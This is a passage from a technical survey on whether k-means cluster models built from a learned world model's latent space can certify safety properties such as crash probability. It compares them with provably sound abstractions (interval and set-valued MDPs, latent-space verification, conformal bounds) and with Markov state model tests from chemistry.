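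A limit on the error in every state would be far more useful, although it would not ensure the right choice of action. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs a task with two actions, where the better action reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and the other with probability $0.5 - \varepsilon/2$. A learned model that estimates the second probability as $0.5 + \varepsilon/2$ ranks the actions in the wrong order, however small $\varepsilon$ is. But choosing the worse action lowers the chance of reaching the goal by only $\varepsilon/2$. An average error over test data gives no such limit on the loss from a wrong choice.

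### The theory of quantised MDPs

The closest positive results come from control theory, where dividing a continuous space into cells is called quantisation. Kara, Saldi and Yüksel (2021), in *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces*, study a finite MDP built almost exactly like a cluster model. They divide the state space into $M$ cells, choose weights for the states in each cell, and use them to average the rewards and transition probabilities. They prove a bound on the difference between the optimal value $\hat V$ of the finite MDP and the optimal value $V^*$ of the original.

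The papers minimise costs, but the results carry over to rewards, here between 0 and 1. One bound uses an average distance. Let $D(z)$ be the average distance from state $z$ to the other states in its cell, under the chosen weights. Assume that moving a distance of 1 changes the reward by at most $\alpha_R$ and the distribution over next states by at most $\alpha_P$ in total variation, which these papers scale like the L1 error. Then

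$$|V^*(z_0) - \hat V(z_0)| \le \left(\alpha_R + \frac{\gamma\,\alpha_P}{1-\gamma}\right) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \sup_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[D(z_t)\right]$$

The $\sup_\pi$ means the average is taken under whichever policy makes it largest. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and both constants equal to 1, the bound is 10,000 times the average distance. The largest possible value is 100, and for the bound to guarantee an error below 5, the average distance must be below 0.0005 under every policy.

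The other bound uses the width $\bar D$ of the widest cell. It replaces total variation with the Wasserstein distance, which is a weaker requirement, and assumes a bounded state space:

$$|V^*(z_0) - \hat V(z_0)| \le \frac{\alpha_R\, \bar D}{(1-\gamma\alpha_P)(1-\gamma)}$$

The bound holds only if $\gamma\alpha_P$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha_R = 1$, it is $917\,\bar D$ for $\alpha_P = 0.9$ and $10{,}000\,\bar D$ for $\alpha_P = 1$, and there is no bound once $\alpha_P$ reaches a value just above 1.01. For the memory of 512 units, where 256 clusters leave a cell at least 30 wide, even $\alpha_P = 0.9$ gives a bound above 27,000. The guarantee for using the finite model's best policy in the original system is weaker than these bounds, by a factor of 2 for the average distance and 200 for the widest cell.

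The theory also settles what counting converges to. Let $\pi_b$ be the long-run distribution of states under the policy that explores the system, which the theory calls its invariant measure. Biçer, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning*, show that the count ratios for cells $B_i$ and $B_j$ converge to

$$P^*(j \mid i,a) = \frac{1}{\pi_b(B_i)} \int_{B_i} P(B_j \mid z,a)\, \pi_b(dz)$$

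This is the weighted average from the section on counting, with the weights now identified. The result holds only if the exploring policy has a unique long-run distribution and tries every action in every cell infinitely often. The formula also uses the same weights for every action, although they usually differ between actions in a trained agent's data.

The 2025 paper distinguishes planning from learning. In planning, someone who knows the dynamics can choose the weights, for example by putting all the weight in each cell on its median, which minimizes the average distance. In learning, someone who counts transitions has to accept the weights that the exploring policy produces. The bound then depends on the distance between two states drawn from the same cell, one from those the worst-case policy visits and one from those the exploring policy visited. If the worst-case policy keeps returning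 to the ten outlying latent states, that distance is about 5, although the states in the data lie about 0.1 from the centre on average. An analyst with a world model can avoid this by sampling transitions from chosen latent states, but must then rely on the world model's predictions there.

### Applying the theory to a latent space

Dreamer's latent space is bounded, as required. Its code is discrete, and each memory unit stays between −1 and 1 because every update mixes the old value with a new one from that range.

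The total-variation condition fails, however, because Dreamer computes the next memory deterministically from the current latent state and the action. If two latent states lead to memories that differ even in the sixth decimal place, they have no possible next latent state in common, so the total variation distance between their next-state distributions is 2, its maximum. No finite $\alpha_P$ can satisfy the condition when such latent states can be arbitrarily close together. Kara and colleagues give an example of a system that can satisfy it, in which smooth random noise is added to the whole next state, whereas Dreamer's randomness enters only through the code.

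The Wasserstein condition could hold, but nobody has shown that a trained Dreamer-type model has an $\alpha_P$ small enough for the bound, and the stretching that Bhand and Joshi measured in much smaller models is not encouraging. Without a known constant, only the theory's weakest result remains, which assumes only that the transitions are continuous. Under that assumption, the finite model's values approach the true ones as the cells shrink, but the theorem gives no rate and therefore no error for any particular number of clusters. Kara and colleagues point out that this weak continuity is all one can generally expect when the state is a belief about situations the agent cannot observe directly. A world model's memory often has to serve much the same purpose as such a belief.

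A crash property causes two further problems. The bounds need a reward that changes gradually with the latent state, but a crash label jumps from 0 to 1. If the closest crashed and undamaged latent states are 0.01 apart, $\alpha_R$ is 100, and if they can be arbitrarily close, $\alpha_R$ is infinite. The bounds also need a discount, which a reachability probability does not have.

*Approximations and Learning for Continuous State and Action MDPs* (Kara and Yüksel, 2023) removes the discount by studying the average cost per step over unlimited time, which differs from the probability of ever crashing. Its main bounds for this setting also require strong mixing, meaning that from every state and under every action, the next state must fall in certain regions with at least some fixed probability. A crashed car stays crashed, so this condition could hold only if every other state also had at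 least some fixed probability of crashing at each step. It fails if the model has a second permanent state, such as a safe arrival.

The systems in this literature are also much simpler than a latent space. One numerical example in Kara and colleagues is a fishery with a single state variable, the size of the fish population, and a discount factor of 0.5. They divide the range of population sizes into between 10 and 200 cells.

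### Using more clusters

Increasing $k$ until the cells are small enough may take an impractical number of clusters. More clusters did improve CASTLE's policies and the match between clusters and automaton states. But for a bounded space with $d$ dimensions, Kara and colleagues guarantee only that the width of the cells shrinks in proportion to $(1/M)^{1/d}$, where $M$ is the number of cells. At that rate, halving the width takes $2^d$ times as many cells. That is 64 times as many for six dimensions, about a million times for 20, and about $10^{462}$ times for a latent state with 1,536 coordinates. For unbounded spaces, the rate guaranteed by Biçer and colleagues is slower still.

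More clusters also leave fewer transitions for each one. In the earlier calculation with 256 clusters and three actions, an L1 error of 0.1 required about 28 million independent transitions. If the latent states vary in only six dimensions, halving both the cell width and the L1 error takes 16,384 clusters and about 450 billion transitions. If each cluster can lead to only ten others, and the analyst knows which, about 450 million transitions are enough. With a fixed amount of data, a larger $k$ reduces the aggregation error but increases the sampling error, and beyond some point the total error grows.

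The strongest argument for more clusters is that latent vectors don't fill their space. A car whose situation depends on six variables may produce latent states on a six-dimensional surface, even if each vector has 1,536 coordinates. K-means places its centres near that surface, so the number of clusters it needs depends on the surface's dimension. This probably explains why modest values of $k$ can work in practice. To turn this argument into a guarantee, the analyst would have to prove that the surface has six dimensions and that the model's latent states stay on it under every policy.

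Smaller cells may not be enough even when the dynamics are known. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) examines finite models that give a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching a goal safely. It constructs a system for which the two bounds stay more than 0.9 apart, however finely one divides the space. The gap arises at the goal region, where the finite model is consistent both with every transition reaching the goal and with none reaching it.

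Increasing $k$ also has no effect on the model error, because a finer cluster model only reproduces the world model's mistakes more faithfully.

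## Constructions that do carry a guarantee

Constructions with a proof replace k-means clusters with cells whose exact shape is known, usually boxes. They also replace transition counts, which average over the recorded states, with ranges wide enough to contain the true probability for every state in the cell. Computing these ranges requires information that clustering does not supply, such as a known Lipschitz constant. The worst case in the resulting finite model is at least as bad as anything the original system can do.

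### Sound abstractions and simulation relations

A finite model is a sound abstraction if it contains every behaviour of the original system. It may also contain behaviours that the system cannot produce, which makes the results more conservative but not wrong.

The usual finite model is an interval MDP. For each state, action and next state, it stores a lower and an upper bound on the transition probability, so it represents infinitely many ordinary MDPs. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Mathiesen et al., 2026) describes the uncertainty as an opponent who picks any distribution within the bounds after each action, and may pick a different one every time. A guarantee has to hold for every choice the opponent could make.

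To prove soundness, they use a probabilistic simulation relation, which pairs original states with abstract ones. In their construction, an original state $x$ is related to the abstract state whose cell contains it. The relation has to meet three conditions:

1. Every possible starting state of the system is related to a starting state of the finite model.
2. An abstract state has the label "crash" only if all the original states in its cell are crashes, and "no crash" only if none of them is. A mixed cell has neither label.
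3. For every related pair and every abstract action, there is an input to the real system and a distribution within the ranges such that the two next states can be drawn jointly and are certain to be related again.

If the cells cover the space without overlapping, the third condition means that the ranges must allow the true distribution over next cells for every $x$ in cell $i$. In particular,

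$$\underline P(j \mid i,a) \le P(j \mid x,a) \le \overline P(j \mid i,a)$$

For the earlier cluster with braking failure rates of 0.02 and 0.30, the range would have to include both rates. The narrow confidence interval around the count-based estimate of 0.048 would not be enough.

When the ranges come from a finite amount of data, the abstraction is only probably sound. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, call an abstraction statistically sound if it contains the true system with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the choice of training data. Their safety guarantee therefore holds with confidence $1-\alpha$, and it states that each run is safe with probability at least $1-\beta$. In one test, they use a version of Mountain Car that estimates the car's position from images. They know the physics and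 the controller exactly, so they need data only for the errors in the estimated position. They also use data from a new environment to calculate how likely the ranges are to still hold there.

### From one cell to a reachability probability

Suppose a car starts somewhere in one cell and brakes in front of a wall. In one recorded transition, it starts at $x$ and stops at $y$. If the dynamics have a known Lipschitz constant $L$, a car that started at another point $x'$ in the cell, with the same random disturbance, would have stopped within $L\,|x-x'|$ of $y$. The analyst can therefore draw an interval around $y$ that contains the stopping point for every start in the cell under that disturbance.

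Out of 1,000 recorded transitions, 700 might have intervals that end before the wall, 50 intervals that lie entirely beyond it, and 250 intervals that straddle it. The 50 are crashes from every starting point in the cell and the 250 could be crashes from some, so the crash probability from any starting point in the cell is between 0.05 and 0.30, apart from sampling error. Nazeri and colleagues count this way, then widen the range with Clopper–Pearson bounds, which are exact confidence limits for a proportion. At 99% confidence, the range in this example becomes about 0.03 to 0.34.

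A model checker can use such ranges in a version of value iteration. For the probability of reaching a goal, the lower bound after $k+1$ steps is

$$\underline p_{k+1}(i) = \max_a\, \min_{P}\, \sum_j P(j)\, \underline p_k(j)$$

where $P$ runs over all distributions within the ranges for cell $i$ and action $a$. To find the minimum, the program gives every next cell its lower bound and then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the cells from which the goal is least likely. Replacing the minimum with a maximum, while keeping the chosen policy, gives the upper bound.

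If the car has to brake once in this cell, its probability of stopping safely is between 66% and 97%. If it has to brake in ten such cells in a row, its probability of arriving safely is between 1.6% and 74%. This range is correct but too wide to be of much use. Smaller cells would reduce the number of straddling intervals, and more data would reduce the sampling error.

The ranges also lose information about how the next cells depend on one another. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with one starting cell and five equally likely groups of disturbances. Group 1 leads to cell 1 or 2, group 2 to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to group 5, which leads to cell 5 or 6. No group is certain to reach any particular cell, so all six lower bounds are 0. The upper bounds are 0.2 for cells 1 and 6 and 0.4 for the others. The opponent can assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.4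 and 0.4 to the first three cells and 0 to the rest. If cells 5 and 6 are the goal, the interval MDP gives a lower bound of 0 for reaching it in one step, although the true probability is at least 0.2 because group 5 always leads to one of them.

Properties without a step limit can be even harder to guarantee. Nazeri and colleagues point out that every upper bound they estimate on a transition probability is above zero, because finite data cannot distinguish an impossible transition from one that has not happened yet. The opponent can therefore add a small crash probability at every step, so the lower bound on the probability of never crashing is 0 regardless of the amount of data.

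### Verification in an autoencoder's latent space

Dividing the original state space into boxes is practical only in a few dimensions. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian divide a learned latent space instead and prove a statement about the original system. Their system is deterministic and includes its controller, so the next state is a function $f$ of the current one, but $f$ is unknown. They use recorded pairs of states and next states to try to find all starting points from which the system reaches a goal without entering an unsafe region.

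**Set-valued dynamics.** When the latent space has fewer dimensions than the original, different original states can share a latent vector and then separate. In the paper's example, a state $(x, y)$ moves to $(x+y,\ 0.1x-y)$, and the latent value is $z = x+y$, so the next latent value is $1.1x$. Both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have the latent value 1, but $(1,0)$ moves to 1.1 and $(0,1)$ moves to 0. Reed and colleagues keep the whole set of possible next values instead of averaging over them, as counting would.

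**Convex encoder.** Each latent coordinate is a convex function of the original state, and the encoder has strictly increasing activation functions and full-rank weight matrices. These restrictions are meant to prevent folding, where two separate regions map to the same latent vectors but the states between them do not, though they do not fully rule it out. The network $\ln(1+e^x) + \ln(1+e^{-x})$ meets all of them but maps $1$ and $-1$ to the same value and $0$ to a different one. An extra check on the network's derivatives, suggested in the appendix, would reject this example.

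Folding matters because the researchers next assume that every point on the edge of a region's image comes from the edge of the region itself. To locate an unsafe region in the latent space, they encode 500,000 random points from the region, take the convex hull of the results, and expand it until it contains the region's whole image with high confidence. For the goal, they underestimate the image instead, removing every part that states outside the goal might also map to.

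The encoder needs a special training loss that favors small sets of next values and accurate reconstruction, stops the latent space from collapsing, and keeps its distances similar to the original ones. The researchers tried 12 reduced versions of this loss with two random seeds each and judged that only three consistently produced a latent space in which verification might be feasible.

**Error bounds.** A Gaussian process predicts a function from examples, together with a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ that tends to grow with distance from the data. If the true function $\Psi$ has a norm of at most $B$, which roughly limits how sharply it can vary, then for noise-free data the prediction $\mu$ satisfies

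$$|\mu(x) - \Psi(x)| \le B\,\sigma(x)$$

For $B = 5$ and $\sigma(x) = 0.01$, the error is at most 0.05. Unlike an average test error, this bound holds at every point. To handle sets, the researchers add a hidden coordinate $c$ that selects one member of the set, and learn the next latent value as a function of $z$ and $c$. They vary $c$ over its whole range, take the interval between the lowest and highest predictions, and widen it by the largest error bound.

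The program builds a finite transition system, without probabilities, by adding a transition from one cell to another whenever the widened set touches the second cell. It labels a cell "yes" if every path from it reaches the goal safely, "no" if no path does, and "unknown" otherwise. It can then split the unknown cells and try again.

If a cell's verdict is "yes", every original state whose latent vector lies in it reaches the goal safely, with a confidence of at least 99.99% in the experiments. The researchers list these states by searching for those that the encoder maps into the cell.

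They report these averages over five trials:

| Original system | Latent dimensions | Share of latent space with "yes" | Time to build the finite model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | 2 | 99.999% | 8 minutes |
| 6 variables | 2 | 100% | 30 minutes |
| 6 variables, with an obstacle | 2 | 47% ± 11 | 70 minutes |
| 26 variables | 2 | 48% ± 4 | 104 minutes |

Working in the latent space helped even with three variables. A finite model learned from data in the original space could not be used to prove that the system reaches the goal, because in the worst case the slow variables never left their cells. With six variables, working in the original space took 51 minutes and gave a proof only for states already in the goal.

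The 26-variable system is a robot that moves in a plane and steers with a neural network. Its state is its position and 24 distance readings. The obstacles are fixed, so the position determines all the readings, which makes the task easier than it would be with 26 independent variables. The learned latent space looked like a flipped and rescaled map of the room.

The percentages are shares of the latent area, so 48% does not mean the robot succeeds 48% of the time. A "no" verdict does not prove failure either. In the six-variable task with an obstacle, only about 40% of trajectories from "no" cells hit the obstacle, and the rest reached the goal safely. The program had treated an area larger than the obstacle as unsafe.

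### What the latent-space proof assumes

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The samples are independent and free of noise, and they contain the full state of the system.
- The analyst knows which states the system can reach in one step from the region under study.
- The function that the Gaussian process learns has a norm of at most $B$.
- There is enough data to learn a suitable hidden coordinate and a suitable measure of similarity between states.

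The 99.99% confidence covers only the mapping of regions, not the chance that $B$ is too small. An analyst can derive $B$ from a Lipschitz constant, but the experiments use a standard class of very smooth functions that excludes many continuous ones. The researchers assume that the true function is within about $10^{-10}$ of a member of this class. Such a member exists for any continuous function on a bounded region, but its norm can be very large, so its existence doesn't justify a particular $B$.

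Continuity is also doubtful in the 26-variable task, because a distance reading jumps when a sensor beam passes the edge of an obstacle. The researchers argue that their hidden coordinate handles these jumps but makes the result more conservative.

Dreamer draws its code at random, so the method does not apply to it directly, and Reed and colleagues list noise as an open question. An analyst could make a world model deterministic by always taking the most probable code, then generate as many noise-free samples as needed. But that model would leave out the random events that make a crash probability worth computing.

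### Unknown systems with random behaviour

Interval MDPs can handle randomness. Lavaei and colleagues proposed building one from repeated transitions out of a single representative point per cell. To estimate a probability to within $\varepsilon$, with a failure probability of at most $\beta$, their formula requires

$$N \ge \frac{1}{4\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. For $\varepsilon = \beta = 0.01$ this is 250,000. They describe the intervals with a Chernoff bound but derive this number from Chebyshev's inequality. Hoeffding's inequality, which is tighter here, would need about 26,500.

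These intervals cover only the representative point. For the rest of the cell, the method uses a stochastic bisimulation function $S(x,\hat x)$, which measures how far the system's state $x$ is from the finite model's state $\hat x$. It must be at least $\alpha\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ for some positive $\alpha$, and its expected value may grow by at most $\psi$ per step. The probability that the two paths ever separate by $\varepsilon$ or more within $T$ steps is then at most

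$$\frac{S(x_0,\hat x_0) + \psi T}{\alpha\varepsilon^2}$$

Lavaei and colleagues fit $S$ to data by solving an optimisation problem. They need Lipschitz constants and a bound on the variance of $S$ after one step, but they don't need to know the dynamics.

Their only example is a jet engine compressor with two state variables. It used 553,559 sampled states, with 783 random repetitions for each state and control input. With 98% confidence, the two paths stay within 0.7 of each other for five steps with probability at least 90%. But the task was to stay inside a square with sides of length 1. The square's centre is 0.5 from the nearest edge, so a tolerance of 0.7 is too loose to certify that the engine stays inside.

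For the controller in this example, Lavaei and colleagues fitted the parameters of the noise distribution and built an ordinary MDP, which lacks the interval MDP's guarantee for a finite sample. The interval method adds an error of $2T\varepsilon n$ for $n$ cells and $T$ steps. With 400 cells and five steps, keeping this error below 0.1 would require $\varepsilon = 0.000025$, which takes 40 billion samples per probability at $\beta = 0.01$.

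Gracia and Lahijanian narrow the bounds, but they must know the noise distribution and be able to compute where each cell can lead. They replace the separate ranges with a set-valued MDP. In their six-cell example, disturbance group 5 has probability 0.2 and leads to the set of cells 5 and 6. The opponent may choose only within this set, so the two cells together must receive at least 0.2. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that their bounds are never wider than those of the interval MDP built from the same cells and disturbance groups.

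For a vehicle with three state variables and 27,001 abstract states, the improvement is large:

| Disturbance groups | Interval MDP | Set-valued MDP |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.048 to 0.976 | 0.411 to 0.969 |
| 101 | 0.479 to 0.972 | 0.707 to 0.963 |

The numbers are average bounds on the probability of reaching a goal safely, and the simulated success rates were between 0.86 and 0.92. With 37 groups, the vehicle succeeded in 87% of simulations under the interval MDP's policy, but the guaranteed probability of success was only 4.8%. The system with the most variables was a four-room temperature model with 20,737 abstract states, where the lower bound rose from 0.857 to 0.975.

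Nazeri and colleagues don't need the dynamics or the noise distribution, but they must know a Lipschitz constant for each coordinate and assume that the noise is independent across coordinates. The independence lets them estimate each coordinate's transition probabilities separately and multiply them. With 30 intervals along each of four axes, a cell and action have 810,000 possible next cells but only about 120 possible next intervals. Because there are fewer probabilities to estimate, each can have a narrower confidence interval at the same overall confidence of 95%.

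For a vehicle with three variables and 1,000 samples per cell and action, the guaranteed success probability rose from 0.09% with an ordinary interval MDP to 26.8%. With 25,000 samples, it rose from 86.1% to 92.2%. The largest case was a robot moving in two dimensions, with four variables, 810,000 cells and nine actions. Its guaranteed success probability was 50.2% with 1,000 samples per cell and action, and 86.8% with 25,000, or about 182 billion simulated transitions in total. The finite model took 3.4 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the ordinary interval MDP.

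Dreamer might satisfy the independence condition, since it computes the memory deterministically and draws the code's variables separately given the memory. But a tiny change in the memory can switch a variable to another value under the same random draw, which violates the Lipschitz condition. The grid would also need too many cells to be practical, as would any grid on a latent space.

### Conformal guarantees for latent world models

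Conformal prediction provides a statistical guarantee without dividing the latent space into cells. *Pixels to Proofs* applies it to a world model that predicts latent states from camera images. The researchers compute the model's prediction error on each of a set of held-out recorded transitions, scale it by a second network's estimate of the prediction's uncertainty, and sort the results. For a plan of $T$ steps and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, they choose a cutoff that a new scaled error exceeds with probability at most $\delta/T$. The probability that any scaled error in the plan exceeds the cutoff is then at most $\delta$. With $T = 20$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a finite cutoff requires at least 399 held-out transitions.

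A planner uses the cutoff to compute a tube around the planned path. It keeps the tube near the calibration data and inside the region that a learned classifier labels safe. If the errors stay below the cutoff, the true latent state should stay inside the tube.

The probability covers only the errors along one plan of limited length, not every latent state or policy, so it cannot supply the worst-case $\varepsilon_P$ that a cluster model needs. It also assumes that the errors during operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors, meaning that their order carries no information. A planner that seeks out unusual situations can violate this assumption. To make it more plausible, the researchers calibrate on rollouts with varied starting states and goals.

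Delgrange and others have trained latent models that are discrete from the start, and they included the terms of an error bound in the training objective.

### Comparison with k-means

| Construction | Input | Main assumptions | Kind of guarantee | Largest case shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means and counting | Latent vectors and transitions | None checked | None for the original system | CASTLE: 8 variables, about 1,000 clusters |
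| Reed and colleagues | Noise-free pairs of states and next states | Deterministic system, full observation, known $B$ | "Yes" for every state in a cell, with high confidence | 26 variables reduced to 2 |
| Lavaei and colleagues | Repeated transitions from chosen states | Known Lipschitz constants and variance limit | Limit on the distance between paths, with 98% confidence in the example | 2 variables |
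| Gracia and Lahijanian | Reachable sets and noise distribution | Both known | Lower and upper bounds on a probability | 4 variables, 20,737 states; 3 variables, 27,001 states |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Noisy transitions | Independent noise per coordinate, known Lipschitz constants | Lower bound on a probability, with 95% confidence | 4 variables, 810,000 cells |
| Peper and colleagues | Runs of a vision-based system | Known physics and controller | Lower bound on the probability of a safe run, with chosen confidence | Mountain Car with images, 2 variables |
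| *Pixels to Proofs* | Images, actions and held-out transitions | Exchangeable errors | Probability that errors stay within limits along one plan | Robot tasks from camera images |

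## Testing, repairing and using a cluster model without a proof

An analyst without an error bound can still look for evidence that a cluster model is wrong. Chemists have done this for more than twenty years with the models they use to study protein folding, which are built in almost the same way.

### Markov state models

A molecular simulation produces long trajectories of atomic positions. To summarise them, chemists describe each snapshot by features such as distances between parts of a protein, usually reduce the dimension of this description, cluster the snapshots and count transitions between clusters. The result is a Markov state model, which is a Markov chain and so has no actions. Chemists also choose a lag time $\tau$, the interval between the two snapshots that count as one transition.

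Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, collect the views of more than ten specialists, who still disagree about how to build these models. Bowman uses thousands to tens of thousands of small clusters. He spreads the centres evenly, as k-centre clustering does, then moves each one towards the densest part of its cluster, because k-centre tends to pick outliers. He uses a standard consistency test mainly to discard very bad models, and regards comparison with laboratory measurements as the real test. For a world model, the equivalent test is comparison with the environment.

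### Predicting held-out rollouts

The most direct test is to keep some rollouts out of the clustering and counting, then compare them with the cluster model's predictions. The analyst should hold out whole rollouts, because neighbouring latent states in one rollout are often nearly identical.

The analyst should compare the model's predictions with held-out rollouts for each starting cluster and each number of steps. Comparing only overall crash rates would reveal little, because under the behaviour policy even a model with random clusters reproduces the crash rate of its own data, and held-out rollouts from the same policy will have a similar rate. The more detailed comparison would expose the earlier error about the car that always takes ten steps to cross a cluster, because the model predicts that some cars leave after one step and none in the held-out rollouts do.

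*Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) bounds how one-step errors accumulate. The error in the predicted distribution after $k$ steps is at most the error in the starting distribution plus the sum of the one-step errors, each weighted by the probability that the model assigns to the cluster at that step. Computing this bound requires the original transition probabilities, but the weights also explain why a held-out test can show a good overall match and still miss a serious error in an important cluster. For example, if a cluster just before a crash receives 0.1% of the probability, completely wrong transitions from it add at most 0.002 to the L1 error per step.

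### The Chapman–Kolmogorov test

If the clusters form a Markov chain, the one-step matrix also determines what happens over several steps. Let $T(n)$ be the matrix of transition frequencies between clusters $n$ steps apart. The Chapman–Kolmogorov test checks whether

$$T(n) \approx T(1)^n$$

Take a delivery robot that spends two steps in a corridor and one at a charging dock, then starts again. Its sequence of clusters is corridor, corridor, dock, corridor, corridor, dock, and so on. Half of all steps from the corridor lead to the dock, and every step from the dock leads to the corridor, so

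$$T(1) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T(1)^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

where the first row and column stand for the corridor. Counting positions two steps apart gives different numbers:

| Two steps later | Predicted by $T(1)^2$ | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor to dock | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Dock to dock | 0.5 | 0 |

The model fails because the corridor cluster merges two situations, one step from the dock and two steps from it.

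Other failures are harder to detect. In the earlier car-and-tunnel example, k-means merged dry and icy daylight roads. In the long run, the model predicts that a car in daylight will be in the tunnel two steps later with probability 0.363, but the true frequency is 0.349. This difference reaches two standard errors only after about 4,600 independent observations. Plots of the test therefore need error bars, which *Markov State Models of protein-protein encounters* (2021) describes as typical practice.

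A model can also pass the test and still be unsafe to use. Suppose a car repeatedly enters the cluster with the two braking situations. Whatever happened before, it arrives 90% of the time in the state where braking fails with probability 0.02, and otherwise in the state where braking fails with probability 0.30. The sequence of clusters is then a Markov chain with a failure probability of 0.048, and the model passes the test for every $n$. But under a policy that always arrives in the second state, braking would fail 30% of the time.

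Chemists often check only part of the transition matrix. *Efficient estimation of rare-event kinetics* (2014) compares the probabilities of being in the same cluster again after $n$ lag times. For a crash property, the important entries are those for transitions into the crash cluster.

The simplest version of the test ignores actions and checks only the chain that the behaviour policy produces. To test the MDP, the analyst has to multiply the transition matrices for a sequence of actions, such as brake then steer, and compare the product with rollouts that followed that sequence. If the behaviour policy chose the second action after seeing the full latent state, those rollouts are a biased selection. Fixing the sequences in advance avoids this bias, but with four actions there are 1,024 five-step sequences for every starting cluster.

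### What a longer lag time hides

When a Markov state model fails the test, chemists usually try a longer lag time. To choose one, they compute implied timescales from the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the transition matrix, which determine how quickly the chain forgets where it started:

$$t(\tau) = -\frac{\tau}{\ln \lambda(\tau)}$$

For a true Markov chain, $t$ is the same at every lag time. For the tunnel car with merged daylight states, it is 0.89 steps at a lag of one, 1.02 at two and 1.60 at ten, and it approaches 1.96, the slowest timescale of the original three states, as the lag grows. The rise is a sign that the clusters have lost something with a lasting effect, in this case the ice. Chemists pick a lag time where the curve has flattened, although *A convergent discretisation method for transition path theory for diffusion processes* (2019) calls the justification for this choice heuristic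 in practice.

Aristoff, Webber and Zuckerman (2026), in *Markov state models revisited*, explain that a lag time works only if it is much longer than the time the system needs to settle inside a cluster, so that the point of entry no longer matters, and much shorter than the time the system then takes to leave. They warn that there may be no single lag time that meets both requirements.

The delivery robot is an extreme case. With a lag of three steps, it is always back where it was, so the transition matrix is

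$$T(3) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix passes the Chapman–Kolmogorov test for every multiple of three steps. The robot docks every third step, but the longer lag skips these visits, so a model checker would compute a probability of 0 that a robot in the corridor ever reaches the dock. A permanent crash state prevents this particular mistake, since a crashed car is still crashed when the interval ends. Dinner and Weare, two contributors to the *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, use the same idea when they stop each trajectory at its first entry into a target.

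A longer lag is also impractical when an agent chooses an action at every step. With four actions and a lag of ten steps, there are about a million action sequences.

### A bias that more data does not remove

Aristoff and colleagues use a system with eight positions in a row to illustrate the damage from merging states. At each step, the system moves left, stays or moves right with probability 1/3 each, except that it stays instead of moving past either end. They group neighbouring positions into four clusters and calculate the transition probabilities that unlimited data would give.

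Their formulas let us compare the true probability of reaching the first cluster before the last with the probability in the cluster model. We can also compare the average time to reach the last cluster from position 2, the inner position of the first cluster.

| Quantity | True value | Cluster model |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps from the first cluster to the last | 60 | 36 |
| First before last, starting in the second cluster | 0.70 | 0.67 |
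| First before last, starting in the third cluster | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The true probabilities are averages over the two positions in each cluster. The cluster model can cross clusters too quickly because it doesn't record where the system entered. A system that enters a cluster from the left needs two moves to leave on the right, but in the model it has a 1/6 probability of doing so at the next step. The model's shortest route to the last cluster takes three steps, while the real system's takes five. The answer to a query with a short step limit could therefore be badly wrong, even though the probabilities without a limit are nearly right.

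The paper derives an exact formula for the error in such reachability probabilities. Let $q^*$ contain the true average probabilities for the intermediate clusters and $q$ those of the cluster model. Let $d$ be the discrepancy that appears when one applies a single step of the model to the true values. Then

$$q - q^* = (I - T)^{-1} d$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $T$ contains only transitions between intermediate clusters. The entries of $(I-T)^{-1}$ are the expected numbers of visits before the run ends. In the example, the discrepancy is −0.0167 in the second cluster and +0.0167 in the third. A run from the second cluster visits it four times on average and the third twice, so the error is 4 × (−0.0167) + 2 × 0.0167, or −0.033.

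The proposed remedy is to take the counts from trajectories that run from the starting region to the target and then restart. This gives the counts the right weights for quantities such as the average time to reach the target. But each new policy needs its own weights, so the remedy does not work for a query such as `Pmax`, which covers all policies.

### Error theory for molecules and its conditions

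Mathematicians have also proved error bounds for Markov state models. In *On the Approximation Quality of Markov State Models*, Sarich, Noé and Schütte (2010) assume that the process is strongly ergodic, which roughly means that it keeps returning to all regions and the effect of its starting state fades. They also assume that it has metastable sets, regions where it stays for a long time before moving on. In *Estimating the Eigenvalue Error of Markov State Models*, Djurdjevac, Sarich and Schütte make similar assumptions to study errors in the eigenvalues.

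Fornace and Lindsey (2025), in *An approximation theory for Markov chain compression*, need no metastable sets. They compress a large, known chain by selecting some of its states, and bound the error at time $t$, measured as a matrix norm, by

$$\frac{3\sqrt{3}}{2\pi} \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{t} \approx 0.83\, \frac{\varepsilon}{t}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is roughly the slowest timescale that the compressed model misses. If $\varepsilon$ is 5, the bound is about 0.04 at time 100. At time 2 it exceeds 2, which the error can never do anyway. The chain must be reversible, meaning that in the long run it makes every transition as often as the opposite one.

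A controlled environment breaks most of these conditions:

- **Reversibility.** Cars crash but do not uncrash, and a robot that drives forward seldom retraces its path backwards.
- **Ergodicity.** Once a run has ended in a permanent crash, it never returns to normal driving.
- **Metastability.** A competent agent may pass through a cluster in a few steps, before its latent state has settled into a typical distribution.
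- **Fixed dynamics.** A molecule follows the same laws throughout, but a new policy changes both the transitions and the mix of latent states in each cluster.

*Meshless discretization of LQ-type stochastic control problems* (2013) derives bounds similar to those for Markov state models, but only for a special class of control problems whose mathematical form makes them much easier to solve than a general MDP.

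### Changing the seed, the number of clusters and the policy

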